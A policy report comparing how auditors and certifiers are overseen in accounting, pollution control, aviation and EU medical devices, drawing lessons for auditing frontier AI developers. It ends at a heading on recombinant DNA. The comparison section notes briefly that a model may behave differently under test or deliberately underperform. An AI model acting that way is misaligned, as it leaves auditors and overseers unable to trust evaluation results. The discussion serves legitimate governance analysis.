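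Some of the board's work may be moving to the SEC. In March 2026 the SEC advertised for managers to run a new group that would pursue auditors' misconduct. Lawyers infer in *Reading Between the Lines* (National Law Review, 2026) that the SEC may take over as the main enforcer, although the SEC has not said so. The SEC's chief accountant complains that, under the present division, firms drag out the PCAOB's cases because it must keep them confidential until they end.

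In June the board also proposed dropping its own 2024 requirement that the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. In August it was preparing to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). But in October it revised its standard-setting plans after asking the public about them for the first time (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB updates agenda after comment period*).

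The PCAOB's separate legal form and funding did little to protect it once its supervisor wanted a different board. Supporters see the changes as bringing an expensive regulator under control, and elected officials do have a claim to set its priorities.

### A trial that changed who paid the auditor

Sarbanes-Oxley created a public board to inspect auditors, but companies still pay the firms that audit them. Three former SEC chairmen had testified in favour of forcing companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress did not adopt the idea. The best test of a deeper reform comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the state regulator.

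Since 1996 Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year and measured pollution. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, could not audit a plant for more than three years running, and risked losing their certificates for false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, while proper sampling at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings.

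The sample was all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers put 233 of them in the treatment group at random and left 240 under the old system. The treatment had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not choose another.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
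- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

The researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at some plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93 per cent of these plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, but the repeat readings found 59 per cent above it. The auditors' figures clustered just under the limit, where they would show compliance without raising suspicion. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

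The treatment cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly at the treatment plants, so the improvement did not come simply from better auditors joining the scheme. The treatment plants then reduced their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure that lets researchers combine different pollutants, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

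The experiment tested the four parts together, so it cannot show how much each contributed, though non-experimental evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus helped. False reports became less common but did not disappear. In each year of the trial, about 30 per cent of plants in the treatment group failed to submit an audit, much as before. The trial lasted only two years, and an auditor and a plant might learn to collude over a longer period.

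Two local conditions also helped. Gujarat's regulator already punished serious violators, which made honest reports matter more. In the year before the trial, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants. Pollution also has a legal limit and a standard way to measure it, so a second team could show that the auditor's reading was wrong.

### Four levels of assurance for AI

*Frontier AI Auditing* borrows an idea from finance, that private experts can examine confidential material and publish a conclusion others can use. Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as one in which a third party, with deep and secure access to non-public information, rigorously checks a developer's safety and security claims and assesses its systems and practices against relevant standards. They want the audit to cover the whole company, because the good behavior of one product reveals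 little about an internal model with fewer safeguards or about how well the company protects its model weights.

Financial auditors and reviewers already distinguish limited from reasonable assurance. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) and give rough estimates of costs and dates, which they call uncertain.

AAL-1 gives limited assurance about one system. A small team spends a few weeks to a few months testing several versions, with some safety filters switched off, and reads a limited set of internal documents. The team would find dangerous abilities that appear in standard tests, but it takes most of what the company says on trust. An audit at this level might cost $300,000 to $600,000. The early example given is a review by METR, a non-profit evaluator, of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models.

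An AAL-2 audit, which provides moderate assurance, takes months and costs perhaps $1 million or more. Auditors interview staff, inspect samples of training logs and records of computing use, and rerun some of the company's own evaluations. They also confirm that the model they tested is the one customers receive. These checks should expose carelessness, selective reporting of good results, and written policies that the company doesn't follow. They would probably miss a determined deception, because the auditors assume the parts they sample are representative.

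AAL-3 provides high assurance. Auditors stay for several years, monitor the developer continuously, and have full access to models and training data and the authority to examine any decision. They should detect most concealment, including a large undisclosed training run, unless somebody has tampered with the monitoring. At this level, someone other than the developer must pay the auditors, as in Gujarat.

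At AAL-4, auditors assume that the developer may be trying to cheat. Several independent teams would make unannounced inspections, check hardware for tampering and offer rewards to whistleblowers. The aim is to provide enough confidence to support an arms-control treaty, for example between the United States and China. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is practical yet. In January 2026 the paper estimated that, with heavy investment, AAL-3 could become practical in early 2027 at the earliest and AAL-4 in late 2027, and that they would cost several million dollars a year.

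Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for every frontier developer and AAL-2 soon for the leading ones. Both levels are better at catching error than fraud. The recommendation seems a reasonable start, provided nobody presents an AAL-1 report as proof that a company is safe. Financial auditors have long struggled with investors who believe that a clean audit opinion rules out fraud.

### An overseer for AI auditors

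The proposed "auditor of auditors" would resemble the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). It would set baseline standards, accredit auditors, inspect their work, and fine offenders or refer them for prosecution. As a non-profit, it could pay more than a government agency, which would help it compete with developers for staff. It could inspect an audit by having a second auditor repeat it with the same access. This would be closer to the repeat pollution readings used to check auditors in Gujarat than to the PCAOB's usual review of an auditor's evidence.

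To prevent capture, Brundage and colleagues want the board to have varied funding and a substantial share of members from outside the AI and auditing industries. They also suggest letting several governments appoint and remove members. The PCAOB's recent history strengthens the case for this, since one administration was able to replace almost the whole board. But a legislature might hesitate to let a board fine domestic companies if foreign governments could dismiss its members. If the legislature kept final control, the board would be about as exposed to a single government as the PCAOB is.

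How to pay auditors is also unsettled. In other fields, auditors often treat a client that provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of their fees as a threat to their independence. There are so few frontier developers that a specialist AI auditor could hardly stay below that share. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent research into other ways to pay. Given the Gujarat evidence, the obvious candidate is to pay auditors from a central pool and assign them to developers, though random assignment would be difficult where only one or two firms know how to test for a particular risk, such as help with biological weapons.

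### Where the comparison breaks down

An accountant who disputes a client's revenue figure can cite a rule. FASB and its predecessors have spent decades writing such rules, and both sides know them before the year begins. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI has no accepted audit criteria that are detailed enough. Existing laws mostly require a developer to have a safety policy without saying what it must contain. An auditor can therefore confirm that a company followed its policy even if the policy was poor.

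Financial accounts also describe a period that has ended, while a safety claim is about what a model will do later, for users and with tools that the auditor may never see. Unlike a ledger, a model may behave differently under test or deliberately underperform. Accountants have working conventions for when an error is material, but nobody has agreed how large a change in a model should invalidate an audit.

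Some audit questions have firm answers. An auditor can establish whether a developer ran the tests it described, reported all the results, and released the same model that it tested. A second auditor can check those findings, so an overseer could begin by punishing auditors for false ones. Somebody else would still have to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

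## Aircraft: a regulator that lets the manufacturer certify its own work

In American aviation, one agency holds most of the powers that are divided among several bodies in medicine and accounting. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the safety rules for aircraft, approves each design and can ground a fleet. But it leaves much of the checking to engineers who work for the manufacturer.

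### How a design gets approved

A company with a new airliner applies to the FAA for a type certificate, which approves the design. The company and the FAA first agree which rules apply. The company then proposes how it will show that it meets each one, by analysis, laboratory tests or flight tests. Somebody has to make a formal "finding of compliance", and FAA pilots also fly the aircraft. A major programme takes around five years. After that, the company needs a production certificate to build the design, and each finished aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate.

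Unlike the regulators of doctors and auditors, the FAA sets numerical limits on acceptable risk in its guidance. A failure that could destroy the aircraft should occur less than once in a billion flight hours, and a "hazardous" one less than once in ten million. The manufacturer proposes how severe to rate each failure, so it influences both the limit that applies and how much scrutiny the failure gets.

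A company that changes an existing design can ask for an amended certificate instead of a new one. It has to reassess the parts it changed and those the change affects, but it can often leave the rest under older rules. The Boeing 737 MAX, approved in March 2017, descended from an aircraft certified in 1967, and parts of it still followed that year's rules. The procedure handled separate changes well but their combined effect poorly, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The FAA had commissioned that review from a team of its own staff, NASA and nine foreign regulators.

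### Why the manufacturer's employees do the checking

The FAA has delegated some of its work for more than 50 years. Since 2005 it has done so mainly through Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which authorises a company to run a unit of its own employees who make findings on the agency's behalf while staying on the company's payroll. Manufacturers also pay Europe's medical device certifiers, but those certifiers are separate firms.

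The FAA delegates certification mainly because of the amount of work. Boeing's ODA unit had about 1,500 people when the joint review examined it, while the FAA office that supervised it had 45, of whom 24 were engineers. That left two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme, and some of them were new. In March 2019 the FAA's acting head, Dan Elwell, told a Senate hearing that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. The FAA also delegates because the manufacturer's engineers know the design better than an outsider could.

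Under ODA, delegates were meant to handle familiar, low-risk work so that FAA engineers could concentrate on new or critical work. This depends on the FAA knowing what is new or critical, which it learns mostly from the manufacturer.

### How MCAS gained authority

The MAX's engines were larger than the previous 737's and positioned differently, which affected its handling. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to keep the handling consistent with earlier versions, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). When a sensor showed that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface on the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

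Boeing had a large financial interest in making the MAX seem similar to the previous model. It had promised Southwest Airlines at least $1 million off each aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots switching to it from that model. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more. These figures come from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and its judgments are harsh, but it draws on internal emails and sworn or recorded accounts from Boeing and the FAA.

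In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to present MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing function, Speed Trim. According to their minutes, calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". One of Boeing's delegates agreed to the plan. However, Boeing described MCAS as new in some of the material it gave the FAA.

MCAS was originally designed for hard turns at high speed and could move the stabiliser by about 0.6 degrees. Flight tests then showed that the aircraft also handled unacceptably near a stall at low speed. On 30 March 2016 two senior managers approved a version that also worked at low speed, where it could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees each time it activated. If the sensor still gave a high reading after the pilot had corrected the aircraft, MCAS could activate again.

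Boeing relied on the pilot to deal with a false activation of MCAS, and assumed the pilot would respond in about four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so it would travel about 1.1 degrees in that time. After ten seconds it would have reached the full 2.5 degrees. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result "catastrophic". The joint review found no studies supporting the four-second assumption, part of which dated from a time when crews watched the autopilot constantly.

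For an MCAS failure classed as hazardous, Boeing also assumed a one-in-a-thousand chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant part of its flight range, which made the failure look less likely. Because Boeing multiplied this chance by the equipment's failure rate, the equipment could fail as often as once in 10,000 and still meet the limit of one in ten million. The joint team thought the FAA had intended the one-in-a-thousand figure for choosing flight tests, not for this calculation.

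### What the FAA's engineers did not know

The FAA at first delegated acceptance of about 40 per cent of the MAX's certification plans, and delegated more as the project went on. It initially kept responsibility for accepting the safety documents that covered MCAS, then delegated that as well.

Boeing's last documented failure analysis of the MCAS software used Revision C of its requirements, which contained only values for high-speed flight. Revision D added values for low speeds, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. Boeing did not update the analysis because it still regarded high speed as the critical case. It also did not update the certification plans to describe the wider role of MCAS. Some FAA staff had received briefings on MCAS, but the details were scattered across documents that went to different groups.

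Hours after the redesign was approved, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to let the company remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the House committee could not establish whether the pilot did. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, though a jury acquitted the chief technical pilot the following year.

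Boeing's delegates had noticed some of the danger. In December 2015 one asked whether a single faulty sensor could set off MCAS. In June 2016 a delegate raised the problem of false readings again, and a colleague replied, incorrectly, that MCAS would shut down immediately. At least four delegates knew about the ten-second simulator test. The committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA, and no rule required them to.

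Boeing's delegates also had reasons to keep concerns inside the company. Under Boeing's procedures, they were supposed to try to settle a problem within the ODA unit before going to the FAA. In a Boeing survey from November 2016, 39 per cent of the delegates who responded reported "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

### The two crashes

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. A sensor fitted the day before gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. On the aircraft's previous flight, a third pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser. The captain did not record this in the maintenance log, so the next crew did not know what had worked.

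The FAA responded by telling airlines which existing emergency procedure to use. That December its risk analysis estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019 another false reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed six minutes after takeoff and killed 157 people. China, the EU and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March.

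The FAA's account of the redesign (2021) lists the dependence on one sensor and the repeated activation as safety issues. The new software compares both sensors and normally activates only once per event. The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020, after 20 months on the ground.

### Whether delegation was at fault

Airline flying became very safe while regulators were relying heavily on delegates. When the joint review reported, the world was averaging one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights, and only one passenger had died in a US airline accident in more than ten years. The US record ended in January 2025, when an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, but the main questions about that crash concerned air traffic control and helicopter routes. Better engines, training and incident reporting contributed to the safety record, so it doesn't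 prove that delegation makes flying safer. But the record makes it hard to argue that delegation is generally reckless, especially as most other aviation authorities also delegate.

The House committee concluded that excessive delegation had weakened the FAA's oversight, but the joint team said the extent of delegation "does not in itself compromise safety" if the agency stays engaged. The joint team also thought that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design.

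The decision about the pilots' manual is the best evidence for the joint team's position. The FAA made that decision itself and still got it wrong, because it lacked the same information. Its managers also sometimes sided with Boeing against their own specialists, for example over protecting the MAX's rudder cables, and the FAA had not delegated those decisions either. If the FAA had taken all the work back, its 24 engineers would have faced the same fragmented documents and commercial pressure.

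Delegation still made matters worse. Once the FAA had delegated review of the MCAS safety documents to Boeing, nothing required it to take that review back when Boeing gave the software more authority. The delegates who asked the right questions depended on Boeing for their pay. On this record, it seems defensible to delegate routine findings, but not to delegate review of a new function that could override the pilot and leave it delegated after a major change.

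### The 2020 law and the door plug

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It kept delegation but changed the terms:

- The FAA approves individual delegates at large manufacturers and assigns its own staff to advise them.
- A manufacturer's supervisors face penalties for interfering with a delegate's work.
- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including about systems that move flight controls without a pilot's command.
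- The FAA must check the assumptions about human behaviour behind a critical design feature before it can delegate findings on it.

These provisions closely match the failures on the MAX. They had less bearing on the next accident, where the approved design was sound but the factory had not followed it. On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel covering an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Boeing workers had removed the panel to allow a repair and put it back without four bolts, and no record showed that they had opened it.

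The 2020 law required an expert panel, which began work before the blowout and reported the month after it, with 27 findings and 53 recommendations. The panel found that Boeing had reorganised its ODA unit in a way that made retaliation against delegates less likely, but that three years after the law, managers could still retaliate through pay and layoff rankings.

The FAA has withdrawn delegated work selectively. In 2019 it stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for finished MAX aircraft, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. In September 2025 it returned part of this work, with Boeing and FAA inspectors issuing the certificates in alternate weeks. Earlier that year it had renewed Boeing's wider ODA authority for three years, to 2028. After the blowout it also capped MAX production at 38 aircraft a month, a limit it raised to 42 in October 2025. Such measures let the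 agency penalise a manufacturer it could hardly shut down.

### An investigator that cannot regulate

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aviation accidents in the United States. Since 1975 it has been independent of the Department of Transportation, which contains the FAA. The NTSB determines each accident's probable cause and makes recommendations, but it cannot write rules, ground aircraft or issue fines. The FAA must respond to its recommendations but may reject them.

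Separating accident investigation from certification matters because an agency that approved a design has a reason to blame the pilots when it fails. Indonesia and Ethiopia led the investigations of the MAX crashes, and the NTSB took part because the aircraft was American. In September 2019 the NTSB told the FAA that manufacturers needed to account for how pilots respond to several alarms at once. In its 2025 report on the door plug, the NTSB blamed Boeing's training and oversight of factory workers and named the FAA's ineffective oversight as a contributing factor, a conclusion the FAA would have found harder to publish about itself.

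The NTSB mostly learns from accidents that have already happened, so it is no substitute for checking a design beforehand. Its independence also has limits. The president nominates its members, and in May 2025 President Trump dismissed its vice chair.

### Developers who know more, and models that keep changing

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for an AI agency modelled on the FAA. Such an agency would depend on developers for information at least as much as the FAA depends on Boeing. A disclosure rule that listed particular tests would miss results like the ten-second simulator run, which nobody had thought to ask for. A better rule would require developers to report any internal result that contradicts an assumption in their safety case, and let their engineers contact the agency without going through a manager.

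Frontier models also change far more often than aircraft, and even Boeing's safety documents fell behind when it extended MCAS partway through a five-year programme. Giving a model more freedom to act without approval would clearly call for a new assessment. Other changes that need one would be harder to spot, because the people making them may believe, as Boeing's engineers did, that they have already analysed the worst case.

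## Medical devices in Europe: private certifiers supervised by national authorities

A company that wants to sell a breast implant in the European Union hires a notified body, one of the private certifiers that member states designate, to check the design and the factory against EU law. The company does not apply to a public agency for approval.

### From legal requirement to CE mark

The EU has regulated many products in this way since 1985, including toys and lifts. The law contains only general safety requirements, traditionally known as essential requirements. For medical devices, the manufacturer must reduce risks as far as possible, and the remaining risk must be acceptable when weighed against the benefit to patients. EU law sets no numerical limit for acceptable risk, so the manufacturer first judges whether the risk is acceptable, and the notified body reviews that judgment.

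European standards bodies, mainly CEN and CENELEC, then write technical standards. Once the European Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a product that follows it has a "presumption of conformity" with the requirements the standard covers. A manufacturer may ignore the standard, but must then prove in another way that its product is safe.

Manufacturers of simple products, such as ordinary bandages, can mostly declare their own compliance. For riskier devices, they need a certificate from a notified body. They can choose any notified body in the EU that is designated for that type of product. They pay its fees, as the polluting plants in Gujarat paid their auditors before the trial. The notified body audits the manufacturer's quality system and reviews technical documents before issuing the certificate. The manufacturer can then put the CE mark on the device and sell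 it throughout the EU.

The national authority that designates a notified body also monitors it and can withdraw the designation. In Germany this is an office of the federal states called ZLG. A different authority often handles market surveillance (collecting reports of accidents, inspecting factories and taking products off the market). A notified body can stop sales of a device by suspending its certificate, and a surveillance authority can ban it directly.

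### The PIP implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a company in the south of France, made silicone breast implants. Its notified body, the large German testing company TÜV Rheinland, first approved its quality system in October 1997. The design file listed a gel from the American supplier NuSil. From October 2002, PIP filled many of its implants with a different gel, according to *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil cases. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP* reported that PIP made the substitute itself to save money.

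TÜV renewed its approval of the quality system in 2002, 2004 and 2007. The EU had moved breast implants into its highest risk class, so TÜV also examined the design file and certified it in March 2004. By then PIP had been departing from that design for more than a year, but TÜV's review could not reveal this because the file described the approved gel.

The factory audits gave TÜV a better opportunity to find the unapproved gel. TÜV counted 13 audits, on average 11.5 months apart, though none took place in 2005. It told PIP about them in advance, and employees hid the gel before the auditors arrived. A commercial court in Toulon found that TÜV had never taken an implant from the production line to analyse its contents.

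PIP also deleted its purchases of unapproved gel from its computer records, but it did not alter the records for NuSil gel. These showed a sharp fall in purchases from 2002 and none in 2004, when PIP made about 20,000 of the implants. TÜV's auditors had checked the purchasing department and did not notice, or did not act on, the shortfall.

French inspectors found the substitute on 16 and 17 March 2010, after the implants had begun to rupture unusually often. PIP went into liquidation two weeks later. Its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, received a four-year prison sentence for fraud.

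About 30,000 women in France had the implants, and more than 18,000 had them removed, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP*. The same article gives a worldwide figure of 400,000, from a lawyer for the victims. Health authorities in France and several other countries advised women to have the implants removed as a precaution. A British expert review in 2012 found that the implants were about twice as likely to rupture as others, but found no evidence that the gel was toxic.

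Accident reports had been slow to reveal the problem. TÜV's lawyers cited a French government report that put PIP's rupture rate from 2002 to 2007 at around 0.04 per cent, in line with other makers, with a rise only at the end of 2009. They also argued that the law did not entitle TÜV to receive accident reports. The certifier had access to the purchasing records and the public authorities had the accident reports, but neither had both. ZLG did ask TÜV in 2007 about PIP's slow handling of accident reports, but this did not lead to an unannounced visit.

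### What the courts expected of the certifier

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, received PIP implants in 2008 and later had them removed. PIP was insolvent, so she sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had looked at delivery notes and invoices. A German court asked the EU's highest court what the law required of a notified body.

In *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. If it had evidence that a device might not comply, however, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court also held that certification exists to protect patients, but that national law determines when they can claim compensation. Schmitt lost her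 case in Germany later that year.

National courts disagreed about certifiers' duties even before that ruling (van Leeuwen, 2017, *PIP Breast Implants, the EU's New Approach for Goods and Market Surveillance by Notified Bodies*). The disagreement continued in France. The Toulon court held TÜV liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed this, and the Cour de cassation set aside the reversal in 2018 (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2021). In 2021 an appeal court in Versailles found for TÜV, while courts in Aix-en-Provence and Paris found against it. The Aix court awarded provisional payments of €3,000 each to more than 13,000 women (DW, 2021, *PIP breast implants*).

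TÜV maintained that nobody could have detected the fraud through the work the law assigned to notified bodies. Its lawyers said that matching gel to implants would have meant separating one NuSil product from seven others, allowing for existing stocks and working out how much gel each type of implant needed. A full reconciliation would have required all of this, but an auditor could have seen without one that PIP had bought no approved gel for a year. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) called the mismatch obvious and said it required further investigation, including unannounced visits.

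In May 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the finding that TÜV had failed in its duty of vigilance. It agreed that the missing purchases were evidence of non-compliance and so triggered the duty described in *Schmitt*. An unannounced visit would have exposed the gel, because PIP's staff hid it only when they knew an audit was coming. The court sent the question of damages back to an appeal court in Lyon because the Aix judges had held TÜV responsible for implants from April 2001, before the fraud began.

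A second ruling on the same day, the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), concerned TÜV's French sister company, which carried out most of the audits as a subcontractor. Its auditors found serious and repeated problems with sterilisation and complaint handling, but played them down and recommended that PIP keep its certificate. The subcontractor had also grown close to PIP and helped set the fee PIP paid the notified body. The ruling allowed women outside the EU to claim, because the CE mark had influenced buyers there too.

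Final compensation took much longer. In January 2026 the Toulon court awarded 371 women between €6,000 and €47,000 each, according to the victims' lawyer, quoted in Swissinfo's *Tribunal francés dicta indemnizaciones para 371 mujeres por implantes mamarios defectuosos*. Most of the women were British. These first final awards came nearly 16 years after the inspection. Liability gave patients someone to claim compensation from after PIP failed, and it gives certifiers a reason to follow up warning signs, but the compensation came far too late for liability to serve as the main check on a certifier.

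### Stricter designation, then a shortage

Until 2013 each member state decided largely on its own which certifiers were good enough, and some states were less demanding than others. A manufacturer needed approval from only one certifier to sell throughout the EU. In 2012 Deborah Cohen, a journalist at the *BMJ*, described an undercover investigation in which reporters invented a hip implant with known design faults and found some certifiers apparently willing to approve it.

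From 2013, teams from the Commission and other member states joined the national authority in assessing notified bodies. The number of notified bodies for medical devices fell from about 80 in 2012 to fewer than 60 by 2018. In 2017 the EU adopted the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which made these joint assessments part of a stricter system. Every notified body had to apply again. Each had to have its own clinical experts, regularly change the lead auditor for each manufacturer, and visit each manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years.

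The rule on unannounced visits directly addresses what went wrong at PIP. Stricter designation is less relevant to that case, because TÜV Rheinland was one of the best-known testing companies in Europe and qualified under the new rules in 2019. Tougher entry requirements would help against the certifiers in the hip investigation, but they could not ensure that a competent certifier looked closely enough at a particular client.

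The new system started with too little capacity. Only 20 notified bodies had qualified when the MDR began to apply in May 2021, a year later than planned because of the pandemic. The Commission had not yet listed any standards under the new law, so manufacturers and certifiers also lacked the usual way of showing that a device complied. The number of notified bodies rose to 36 by January 2023 and to about 50 by 2025.

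Manufacturers had to replace roughly 23,000 certificates issued under the old law, most of which would expire by May 2024. By October 2022, notified bodies had received 8,120 applications under the MDR and issued 1,990 certificates. Getting a certificate typically took 13 to 18 months. The number of certifiers was part of the problem, but each device also needed more evidence than before, and notified bodies complained that many manufacturers had applied late or with incomplete files.

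In March 2023 the EU gave manufacturers of the riskiest devices until the end of 2027 to replace their old certificates, and manufacturers of most other devices until the end of 2028. Manufacturers qualified only if they applied for a new certificate by May 2024 and signed a contract with a notified body by September 2024. The EU has also extended the deadlines for diagnostic tests, which come under a separate regulation, to as late as the end of 2029. It repeatedly extended the deadlines to prevent product shortages and let notified bodies catch up, according to RAPS's *EU Commission proposes major reforms to MDR*. The extensions also kept devices on the market under the certificates that the 2017 reform was supposed to replace.

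The EU might have avoided much of this by designating enough certifiers before it set an expiry date for old certificates. The fixed deadline gave each certifier leverage over manufacturers, who might have nowhere else to go if their applications failed. It also pressured governments to relax the rules, which they eventually did. The same could happen with frontier AI if a law required a report from an accredited evaluator before release when no more than one or two evaluators had qualified.

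### Reforms in 2025 and 2026

An early change reduced the supervision of notified bodies by scheduling each one's first complete reassessment after five years instead of three. Medtech Insight's *European Commission Proposal To Free Up Notified Body Time* linked this change to the urgent need for more certifiers. It frees staff at the notified bodies and the authorities that supervise them, but a weak notified body could go longer without a full examination.

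Manufacturers had complained of high costs and unpredictable timetables, according to Mason Hayes & Curran (2025). In December 2025 the European Commission responded with its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). Certificates would no longer expire after five years, and notified bodies would instead carry out periodic reviews based on risk (Morgan Lewis, *European Commission Issues Proposal to Simplify Medical Devices Regulations*, 2025). Manufacturers could rely more on data from equivalent devices and on non-clinical evidence. The proposal would also amend the list that connects device law to the AI Act, which gives notified bodies a role in checking some AI systems.

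Ending five-year certificates may reduce safety only slightly if the reviews are thorough. TÜV renewed PIP's approval twice after the fraud began, so a scheduled renewal does not guarantee that a device is safe. The proposal to accept less clinical evidence is harder to judge, because some problems with implants appear only after years in patients.

Four days earlier, the Commission had published a separate draft regulation on how notified bodies work. It covers timelines, quotations and cost transparency, according to Reed Smith's *EU proposes to simplify medical devices rules*. Simmons & Simmons expected its adoption by summer 2026 (*EU proposes overhaul of MDR & IVDR*, 2026). The wider proposal needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states, and was still going through the Parliament in March 2026 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

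### Software that changes after approval

An implant usually keeps the same design for years, but a manufacturer may want to update medical software every few weeks. Under the MDR, the manufacturer must tell its notified body about substantial changes to its quality system or range of devices. For devices in the highest risk class, the notified body must also approve any change that could affect safety, performance or the conditions of use, and then add a supplement to the certificate.

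The extended deadlines also gave some manufacturers a reason to leave their software unchanged, even when they knew how to improve it. A device can stay on the market under an old certificate only if its manufacturer makes no significant change to its design or purpose. Under EU guidance, altering an algorithm can count as a significant change. A manufacturer that made such a change would need a new certificate and would have to join the queue for one.

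The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a quicker option, the predetermined change control plan. Congress wrote it into law in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI devices two years later. The plan, submitted with the manufacturer's original application, describes the future changes, explains how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assesses their risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the agreed method and the device keeps its intended use.

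Suppose that a program looks for signs of stroke on brain scans. In tests it finds 360 of 400 strokes and raises a false alarm on 8 per cent of healthy scans. It performs less well on images from a new scanner, so the manufacturer expects to retrain it. The approved plan lets the manufacturer add images from that scanner to the training data. A new version must still find at least 360 of 400 strokes, with false alarms on no more than 10 per cent of healthy scans. EU guidance puts software that guides treatment for acute stroke in the highest risk class, so the two systems would treat updates as follows:

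| Proposed update | United States, with the plan | European Union, under the MDR |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained version finds 372 strokes, with 9% false alarms | The manufacturer tests it, records the result and releases it | The notified body must approve it first |
| Retrained version finds 384 strokes, with 14% false alarms | The plan does not allow release, so the manufacturer must improve it or apply to the FDA | The notified body decides whether finding more strokes justifies the extra false alarms |
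| New version also looks for brain tumours | Outside the plan, so the manufacturer needs a new FDA review | The notified body must assess the new purpose |

The American plan saves time on the first update because the regulator has already decided what counts as good enough. The manufacturer runs the test, though, and a company that tries many versions on the same 400 scans may get one that passes by luck. A good plan therefore requires fresh test data and records of every attempt. The FDA can inspect those records, but only after the update has been used on patients.

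The Commission's December 2025 proposal would let manufacturers and notified bodies agree on similar plans. This could relieve the shortage of certifiers more than faster paperwork would, because one review could cover many updates. But a certifier would need enough expertise to judge the test method in advance, and a poorly chosen limit would affect every version released under it.

The stroke program has one purpose, and doctors can determine whether a patient had a stroke. A frontier model has no fixed set of uses, and retraining may give it abilities its developer did not plan. A change control plan could still cover narrow updates, such as a revised filter for dangerous requests, if the developer had to show that the new filter blocked at least as many of them as the old one. Such a plan would be a poor basis for approving a larger training run in advance, because neither the developer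 nor the regulator could predict which tests the resulting model would need.

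## Recombinant DNA: an expert committee that approved experiments

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms, for example by putting a human gene into a bacterium. From 1976, a US government funding agency, advised by an expert committee, decided which of these experiments its grantees could do and with what precautions. This is the closest precedent for permission to train a model, because the agency was giving permission to do research.

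### From a pause to a set of rules

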